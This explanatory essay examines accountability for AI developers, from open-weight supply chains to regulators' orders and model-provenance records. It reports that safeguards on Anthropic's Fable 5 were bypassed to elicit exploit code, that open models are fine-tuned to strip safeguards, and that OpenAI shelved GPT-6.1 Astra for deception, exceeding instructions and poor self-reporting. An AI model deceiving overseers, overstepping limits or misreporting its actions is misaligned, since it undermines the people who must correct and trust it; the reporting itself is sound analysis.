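# Holding AI developers to account: large companies and distributed open-source development

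## Who makes and distributes AI models, and what it means to hold them to account

Accountability in artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who must answer for an AI model, to whom, and what happens if the answer is poor. The best-known models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come from large companies that run them as a service. Other models circulate as files that anyone can download, change and pass on, and those who do so include large firms, universities, hobbyists and criminals. Governments have to write rules for both. Most accountability rules assume a company with directors, investors, an address, revenue and servers it can switch off, so they are hard to apply to a file that thousands of strangers have copied.

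### What accountability means

In political talk, "accountable" is mostly a compliment for a body that behaves openly and fairly. Mark Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue. Enforcers can do little with it because people disagree about what fair behaviour is. His other concept, accountability as a mechanism, is the useful one here. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

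The standard example of accountability is a minister before parliament. Members demand an explanation for a failed policy, question the weak points, reach a judgment, and can call for a resignation. A minister who publishes every document but never takes questions is transparent, but Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition for accountability. He also requires that consequences be possible, even if nobody imposes them, because a minister who cannot face any is only volunteering information. Consequences can be informal. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, had to answer allegations of nepotism and corruption in court, and the bad publicity itself damaged her career.

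An AI company can be held to account in much the same way as the minister. If its chatbot gives dangerous advice, a regulator with the right powers can write to its registered address, demand the test records and fine it. Hundreds of employees may have contributed to the fault, and outsiders can rarely tell who did what, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. Bovens describes how courts and regulators get round this by treating the organisation itself as the actor and holding it to account for the collective result, an approach that works only where there is an organisation.

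Holding someone to account happens mostly after the event, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also stresses. But actors who expect questions tend to behave differently beforehand, so a developer who expects none has less reason to change its behavior.

### Weights, fine-tuning and hosted access

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) explains that training code runs on specialised chips and works through the training data to produce the weights, and separate code then uses the finished weights to turn a user's input into an output. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at that size, the weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without help from the people who trained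 it.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on much less data, to change its behaviour. A medical software firm might fine-tune a model on patient records, while someone else might fine-tune the same model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

Companies that keep their weights private offer hosted access instead. The model runs on the company's servers, and customers reach it through a chat page or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Because every request passes through its service, the company can check who its customers are, log what they do, and cut them off. Many safeguards are part of this service rather than the weights, including filters on inputs and outputs and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator adds to the user's text. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in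 Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the weights can trivially disable the external filters.

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. People often call such models open source, but on the stricter definition most of them are not. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, asks for the freedom to use, study, modify and share. In AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), that means publishing the weights, the training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer built them. For Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), analysts checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe. Licences can fall short too. Under the licence for Meta's Llama 3.1, companies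 with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission, and everyone has to observe a list of banned uses. Models that share far more do exist, among them Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, and a Swiss national model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers. (Legal definitions of open source differ again.)

The distinction between open-weight and fully open-source releases affects what outsiders can learn about a model more than it affects the developer's control. Weights alone are enough to run, alter and copy a model, so a developer gives up about as much control with either kind of release. A fully open-source release also gives outsiders evidence of what went into the model. With only the weights, they cannot check this, and a regulator who wants to know still has to ask the original developer.

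### The chain of actors

A closed model usually reaches its users from one company, or from a few working under contract. An open-weight model may pass through several people or organizations in different countries before it reaches users, which Casper and colleagues cite as one reason it is hard to decide who should be held responsible for harm.

The original developer, which trained the model from the start, knows the most about its data, test results and safeguards. Until release, it can change or withhold anything. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the control it loses afterwards. It cannot monitor how people use the model, trace misuse to its source or recall old copies. It can publish a corrected version, but only some users may choose to install it. It keeps its licence terms, its own hosted service and its decisions about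 the next model. Business contracts may also give it some say over its biggest users, though none over others who have a copy. In September 2026, for example, Moonshot was discussing revenue-sharing deals under which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would run Kimi for customers, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

A modifier knows what it changed, but with most models it cannot know what the original training data contained. Some modifications are hostile. Casper and colleagues report that there are thousands of open-weight text models that modifiers fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Other modifications weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data had this effect, so a modifier may release a less safe model without realising it. A modifier controls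 its own version completely until publication. After that it is in the same position as the original developer, usually with less money and sometimes without a public name.

Hosts store model files and offer them for download. Hugging Face carries models of every kind, Civitai is known for image models, and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, mostly holds code. A host can see which account uploaded a model, how the uploader described it and how often people download it. Casper and colleagues put Hugging Face downloads of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at over 3 million a month. The host can remove a model's page or close the uploader's account, but it cannot see the computers that already have the files, and any of their owners can upload the model somewhere else.

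"Hosting" can also mean running a model on one's own servers for paying customers. A firm that does this is a deployer, because it handles the requests. Deployers see what users ask and what the model answers, and they choose the filters, the system prompt and who gets access. Two services with identical weights can therefore behave very differently, as Nobel and colleagues note. When harm comes through a commercial product, the deployer probably has the most practical control, and a lot of use runs through such services. On OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models, eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 were open-weight, according to Mozilla. But a deployer can also be one person running a model on a home computer, in which case nobody else sees the requests or the answers.

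In a volunteer project, knowledge and authority are divided among many people. EleutherAI, then a loose online collective, released the open model GPT-J in 2021. Criminals later built WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails, on top of it, according to Nobel and colleagues. The maintainers of such a project control its page, its name and what goes into the next version, but not what people do with copies of the current one. Some contributors to open projects are not hobbyists. In a 2020 survey of open-source software contributors, 48.7% were paid by their employer for the work.

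In decentralised training, one model trains on machines in many places, often with different owners. The owner of one machine may know little about the model and can do little beyond withdrawing that machine. Whoever coordinates the run knows more and can change the software, at least until the finished weights are public. Nobel and colleagues mention the practice only in passing, as something startups are exploring while most developers still depend on large data centres. If they are right, even a decentralised run often has a company coordinating it.

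### Who makes the strongest open-weight models

Companies make the strongest open-weight models, not volunteers like those associated with early open-source software. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models with publicly available closed ones on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind closed models. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Nvidia and OpenAI have also released model weights.

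These firms have boards and investors, like other companies. Moonshot's backers include Alibaba and Tencent, and a funding round valued it at $50 billion. China Money Network put DeepSeek's value at around $74 billion and Z.ai's market value at $66 billion. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* cites a Chinese press report that Moonshot has applied to list its shares. To qualify, the company had to move its legal home from an offshore structure to mainland China. Authorities that can require that move can presumably also make the company answer questions about a model.

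The motives are largely commercial too. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) argued in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that giving away the weights could let the model spread on other companies' machines. When Amazon (2026) announced Ergo, it cited customers who wanted to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Nobel and colleagues read Meta's release of Llama as a calculated attempt to make its design the industry standard and undercut rivals that charge for access.

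So the accountability gap has two parts, which need different remedies. First, companies lose control of a model when they release it. Moonshot can answer a regulator's letter, pay a fine and change its next release, but it cannot switch off other people's copies of K3. Second, some developers don't work for a company. When someone fine-tunes models at home under a pseudonym, a regulator may have nobody to contact. Requiring Moonshot to test its models before release would not help identify that person, and finding them would not remove the copies of K3 already in circulation.

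A single case can involve both a company and open-source developers. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The original model may come from an identifiable company, but that company no longer controls what people do with the weights, and whoever modified the model may be anonymous.

Organisations that develop AI outside companies can still be held to account. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language. A court can treat the broadcaster or the Swiss consortium as one actor, as it would a firm. Developers with no organisation are harder to hold to account. On present evidence, they do not train the strongest models. They can modify these models, but Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest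 ones takes substantial computing power and skill, which for now limits who can misuse them.

### Why people value openness

Openness makes enforcement harder, but its supporters value it for several reasons, including scrutiny and competition. Outside researchers can test a developer's claims on the model itself, and a fuller release lets them examine more. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and watched how the model memorised or forgot it. The Open Source Initiative says this experiment was possible only because Ai2 had published the data and intermediate versions of the model. On competition, Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, put the best open model three points behind the leading closed model on capability in September 2026, at 60% of the price.

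Privacy matters most to users with sensitive records. A hospital can run Llama 3.1 without sending patient data to anyone, and in a study that Nobel and colleagues cite, the model performed about as well as leading closed models on complex diagnostic cases. Another benefit is independence from a few large firms, though it is partial because the chips still come from a handful of suppliers. The Māori-language broadcaster works for speakers who offer little or no commercial market, under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them.

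Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, go further and write that open-weight models face "external accountability" that closed ones do not. This is an overstatement under Bovens's definition. A researcher who finds a flaw in downloaded weights can publish better evidence than one who can only send questions to a chatbot. But the developer has no duty to reply, and need not face any consequences, unless a forum with power over it takes up the matter.

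### The questions an enforcer must answer

For a court or regulator, holding any of these actors to account comes down to a series of questions:

1. Who is responsible for the model, or for the change that made it harmful?
2. What duties does that person or organisation owe?
3. Do the rules allow the release of the weights at all?
4. Did the actor do what the duty required?
5. Can the enforcer reach the actor, who may be abroad or anonymous?
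6. Can anyone stop the harm while copies remain in use?
7. Who pays for the damage?

The order is not strict. A host can take down a model even if nobody has identified its maker, and a known developer may pay for harm it can no longer stop.

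## What boards, shareholders and regulators can make a large AI company do

The directors of a large AI company can block a release, and its shareholders can vote on how it behaves. Regulators can order it to change or withdraw a product, sometimes after a tip from another company or an employee. How weak accountability in distributed development looks by comparison depends on how well these powers work in practice.

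### Directors and safety committees

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor serious risks to the business. The state's Supreme Court applied this duty in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The court let a shareholder sue the directors because, on the facts alleged, the board had no system for overseeing food safety. Directors of an AI company who had no way of hearing about dangerous test results would probably face the same kind of claim. But the duty is fairly easy to meet, and directors who receive the reports and then make a bad decision are usually not liable. The claim belongs to the company, so a member of the public harmed by a model cannot bring it.

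Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which means that their directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. OpenAI took this form in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the restructuring, because a charity controlled the company, and they let it go ahead on conditions:

- The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
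- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the company's mission and not its shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, even one that OpenAI's own rules would allow.
- The company must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

In 2024, OpenAI had already given the committee authority to delay launches, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. The company could have reversed that arrangement, but the conditions made it a commitment to two law-enforcement officials. The committee's parent, the foundation, is less independent of the company than it sounds, because nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect.

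OpenAI's handling of its Astra models in 2026 is the best evidence so far of what internal controls can do. In August the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this as its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability under the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. Given suitable tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to attack a wide range of well-defended targets without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI judged that stronger protections made the release acceptable.

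On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorised limits and one of reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

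OpenAI made a real sacrifice by giving up a flagship launch a few weeks beforehand. But it set the standard, ran the tests and interpreted the results itself for both models, and it confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Jain, an employee, gave the reasons in public, so it is hard to tell how much the board committee influenced the decision.

### Shareholder votes

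Shareholders of a listed company can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting. In the United States most of these proposals are advisory, so a board may ignore one even if a majority votes for it, though few boards like to do so.

In 2024, shareholders asked both Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. The proposals won about 18% of the vote at Alphabet and about 17% at Meta. These figures understate support among ordinary investors, because the founders of each company own most of a class of shares that carries ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control just over half of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% at Meta. Assuming Zuckerberg voted against the proposal, more than 40% of the votes outside his control went in favour.

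Shareholder proposals on AI have won more support at companies without a controlling founder. In the same year, requests for more openness about the use of AI won about 37% of the vote at Apple and 43% at Netflix. Those also failed, but a board that sees 43% support has to worry that a similar proposal could pass the next year, while Meta's board mainly has to satisfy Zuckerberg.

Anthropic and OpenAI were still private companies in mid-2026, so the public had no such vote at either. Anthropic has an unusual substitute, a trust whose members hold no shares but can choose a majority of the company's directors. If Anthropic lists its shares, as it is preparing to do, other investors will be able to bring proposals. The votes at Alphabet and Meta suggest that these will have little effect unless voting rights are distributed fairly evenly.

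### The order of 12 June 2026

A regulator can act without the founders' consent. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off its two newest models three days after their release.

The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, tested Fable 5 and found prompts that got past its safeguards. In response to these prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

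Officials learned of the problem from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that the administration then asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that immediately barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without an export licence. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online. Anthropic complied, but its *Statement on the US government directive to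 suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow flaw.

### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick used the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. These rules let the department notify a company in confidence, through an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that the June order was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

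Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China. It fits the order poorly because the order applied to foreigners of every nationality and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is broader. It allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, but the department still had to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

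Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. People who use Fable 5 receive answers but never see the weights or the code, so the Harvard essay doubts that Anthropic was releasing anything. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that the existing law did not clearly cover it.

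The government's side has two main arguments. The first is that access to a model might amount to a slow transfer of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay counters that the regulations do not treat sharing the runnable version of an ordinary program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. The second argument, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some of the model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, not particular kinds of answer. A ban that broad would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether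 they could.

Export law fits the weights much better, because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers, so controlling their export would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and almost none of its customers. Published weights raise different problems for export control. The critics probably have the better case on the wording of the rules, but that did not keep the models running in June, because Anthropic complied before it argued.

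### How the order ended

The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. The company had an interest in that result, but it is specific enough for others to check. If it is right, the order took a hosted model away from its users while a model from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi line could still produce the same demonstration.

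Fortune (2026) reported that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick during the negotiations that followed, and that officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

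Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It promised federal testers expanded early access to its most capable models.

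A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models and their answers were informational material, which a separate sanctions law protects from control. A week later, the department lifted its order under a negotiated agreement that left the legal question unresolved.

Anthropic turned down an informal request to withdraw Fable 5 but obeyed a formal order within hours, a difference that is useful to anyone designing rules. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests the company had financial reasons for then becoming more cooperative. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, it had filed for a stock-market listing, and it relied on federal contracts. The risk that the government might switch off its products at any time could put off buyers of its shares.

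The order was a very strong demonstration of government control, but it was poor accountability because the government acted before asking questions. Anthropic says that Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials offered only verbal evidence. It is also unclear what standard the company had failed to meet. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants it set out in a statute with a fair and transparent process.

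*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes the requirement. The Commerce Department later did something similar using regulations meant for exports.

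### Grok and the regulators of several countries

The June order came from the government of Anthropic's home country. Regulators elsewhere have less direct power over an American company, but they can threaten its access to their markets. They did this in January 2026 over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on his social network X. Users had found that Grok would edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them undressed or in sexualised poses.

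The company restricted Grok's image generation in two steps. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make the images, but subscribers still could. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia did so on 11 January. On 12 January the British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January. The same day, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. Bonta sent xAI a demand to stop on 16 January, and the European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, and Indonesia lifted its block with conditions on 1 February.

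X changed the product before any of these investigations had finished, so the prospect of fines and lost markets, along with the public outcry, seems to have been enough to make it act. But in early February, Reuters reported that Grok still produced sexualised images of people in some of its journalists' tests, even when they told it that the people had not consented. Regulators could still go back to the company, though, and the company could alter what Grok did for every user with one change to its servers.

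### What outsiders can find out

The Commerce Department acted on Fable 5 because Amazon had told it about the flaw. Regulators usually have to rely on what developers publish, and a few states now set minimum requirements for those disclosures. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act make the largest developers publish a safety framework and assess the risk of catastrophic harm. These developers must also report serious incidents, within 72 hours under New York's law and on a timetable that depends on severity under California's. Congress has not passed an equivalent.

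Lawmakers have been less willing to require outside evaluation. According to CSIS, they amended S.B. 53 in July 2025 to make developers hire an independent evaluator, but removed that requirement before the final text, which only makes developers disclose whether they used one. New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois has since approved a law, S.B. 315, that requires outside evaluation.

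S.B. 53 took effect in January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, or about a millionth of Anthropic's May valuation. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published framework required. OpenAI denied it and said the group had misread the framework. Compulsory publication let the group compare what OpenAI had promised with what it did, but the group cannot sue under the law because only the attorney general can enforce it. With fines this small, the main deterrent is probably embarrassment.

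Employees see more of what happens inside a company than any watchdog does. S.B. 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who report catastrophic dangers and requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. CSIS found whistleblower protection in most of the frameworks it compared, though not in the RAISE Act. Staff can also put pressure on a company by leaving, as long as they are hard to replace. Several senior safety staff left OpenAI before the company paused some of its training in August 2026, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

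The most thorough outside review so far came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) examined the evidence for this claim, including examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

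The withheld examples led METR to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the published report would have overestimated the monitoring. This is a good argument for giving auditors access to confidential material. It also suggests that readers should be careful with other companies' published reports when no outsider has seen the evidence behind them.

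### How much accountability companies face

METR could question and judge Anthropic's evidence but could not impose consequences, while Lutnick imposed a severe consequence after very little questioning. Accountability in Bovens's sense needs both questioning and consequences, and no American regulator seems to provide both routinely for the most capable models. The attorneys general of Delaware and California come closest with OpenAI, because they negotiated conditions and can go to court over them. Their power comes from OpenAI's history as a charity, so they have no similar power over Google or Meta.

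Companies still largely choose their own tests, judge the results and decide what to disclose, so their advantage in accountability over a well-run open project is smaller than their size suggests. The difference is much larger when a model already in use has to be stopped. After one letter from Lutnick, two models went offline worldwide in an evening, but nobody could send such a letter to everyone with a copy of Kimi.

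## Finding out who is responsible for a model

The Commerce Department knew where to send its letter about Fable 5, but when several strangers have changed an open-weight model one after another, an enforcer first has to find out who they are and which of them caused the harm.

### The problem of many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, listed "many hands" as one of four barriers to holding anyone to account for harm from computer systems. Many people contribute to a system, and the person whose action most visibly led to an accident is often not the one who made the decision that mattered. The other barriers are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting software companies own programs without accepting liability for them.

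A standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she ignored them, and so missed that the machine was set to give an overdose. Any one of these failures might have been harmless without the others.

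The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine had a manufacturer that a court could treat as a single actor. Finding a single responsible actor is harder when developers reuse models. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out that a system may now contain a pre-trained model that many people built, so responsibility is hard to assign within the model as well as in the system around it. They still regard tracing the harm as a technical problem that people can solve.

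According to the encyclopedia, most philosophical accounts hold a person responsible only if they had some control over the outcome, could have known about the danger, and were free to act differently. Courts have their own tests, but it makes sense to ask about control and knowledge at each step in developing and releasing a model. Freedom matters less here because hardly anyone has to publish a model.

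### One chain, from base model to user

Suppose a health app tells a man he can safely take two medicines together. He takes them and ends up in hospital. The app's model began as a company's base model. Other people then fine-tuned it, merged it with another model by combining the two sets of weights, and compressed it by storing each weight less precisely.

| Who, and what they did | What they knew | What they could have done |
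|---|---|---|
| A company released the base model, which usually told people to check with a pharmacist | Its tests had shown that the model missed some dangerous drug combinations, and its documentation mentioned this | Fix the fault or delay the release; afterwards, little except publish a warning |
| A hobbyist with a pseudonym fine-tuned it to give direct answers | The disclaimers were gone, though the hobbyist had not thought about medicines | Keep the medical warnings, or tell downloaders about their removal |
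| A second hobbyist merged it with a model trained on medical exams | The names of the two parent models, but not their faults | Test the merged model on medical questions |
| A volunteer group compressed it to run on phones | Almost nothing, because a script processed hundreds of models | Copy the earlier warnings across, and compare answers before and after |
| A small firm built the app | Customers would ask about medicines | Test the answers, check them against a drug database, or pick another model |
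| The man used the app | The app offered health advice | Ask a pharmacist |

The firm that built the app is the most responsible. It knew what people would use the model for, and it could have stopped the bad answer with a fairly ordinary check. The company that released the model's weights knew more about the fault but lost most of its control on release. Even so, Cooper and colleagues suggest that a model's creator may be partly at fault if it did not specify clearly what the model was for.

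The responsibility of the two hobbyists and the volunteers is harder to judge. Casper and colleagues note that merging and compression can each weaken a model's safety, so even the group that meant to change nothing may have helped make the model less safe.

The answer would be different without the app. If the man had downloaded the compressed copy and run it on his own computer, he would have been both deployer and user, and no firm would have run the model for him. The best remaining candidate to hold responsible would probably be the first hobbyist, who removed the warnings and whose name nobody knows.

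If every version of an open model is still online, anyone can ask each one the man's question and see where the warning disappears. With a closed model, that would take the company's cooperation. But even with an open model, an investigator has to know which versions to test, and that depends on what each uploader recorded.

### How well uploaders document their models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to build family trees. The links come from a field where uploaders can name the model they started from. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, and some other trees were nearly 40 generations deep.

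The researchers also collected model cards, the pages on which uploaders describe a model's training, uses and limits. About a third of the models had none. Where a parent and its child both had cards, the parent's was roughly twice as long on average. About 30% of derivative models had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". Licence terms also often changed from parent to child. In the example, the company's note about drug combinations would have reached the app's developer only if each of three new cards had repeated it.

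These trees include only the relationships that uploaders declared, and most uploaders declare nothing. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found that only 25.8% had usable information about a parent. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% lacked it. Some models have no parent, but probably not many, since the paper classed 99.6% of the models on the site as fine-tuned. It also warns that declared parents can be wrong, because people copy the entries from other pages or edit them.

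There are too many models to check by hand. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face had over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023. Less than three years later, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) counted 2,942,466 public models in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. Uploaders added about 1.15 million in 2025, or more than 3,000 a day.

Erfan and colleagues then ran a tool on the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads to turn each model's public information into a standard list of ingredients. Licences appeared in 73% of the lists, training datasets in 39%, technical limitations in 16.7%, an assessment of safety risks in 9.8%, and a meaningful description of the model in only 0.22%. The lowest figures are probably too low. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the models, which is implausible because model cards exist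 partly to give one, and the researchers acknowledge that the tool's limits in extracting information may have affected the results. The figures for datasets and licences look more reliable.

Every model on the site has an account name attached, but the name may not identify anyone. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models, counting each user at most once a day per model. Models uploaded by individual users with no declared organisation accounted for 17% of downloads up to 2022 and 39% in 2025, while the share for companies' models fell from 69% to 37%. The 39% includes people who use their real names, but an enforcer will now often have to start with a username instead of a company.

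Longpre and colleagues also found that people increasingly get models from intermediaries that compress or repackage other people's work. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of downloads of recently created models. Intermediaries like the volunteers in the example are therefore common, and they may be well placed to preserve warnings, since so many copies pass through them.

Good records for a few thousand of the three million models would let an enforcer trace a large part of ordinary use. Longpre and colleagues picked the 200 most downloaded models in each week over five years. These lists contained only 2,875 different models, which made up about half of all downloads. However, such records could easily leave out a harmful model that a small group passes around.

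Companies are easier to map. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts from 36 large model providers and links about 9,700 organisations, using automated searches of news stories, press releases and other public documents. The map could help a regulator see which firms supply models, chips or money to which others. It leaves out private deals and includes only organisations, so neither hobbyist in the example would be on it.

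### Tracing a model when the records are missing

The easiest clues to find are in the files and text that come with a model. Training software often writes the parent model's name into a configuration file, so the name can still be there when the uploader leaves the public field blank. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) combined the two sources and found no disagreements where a model had both.

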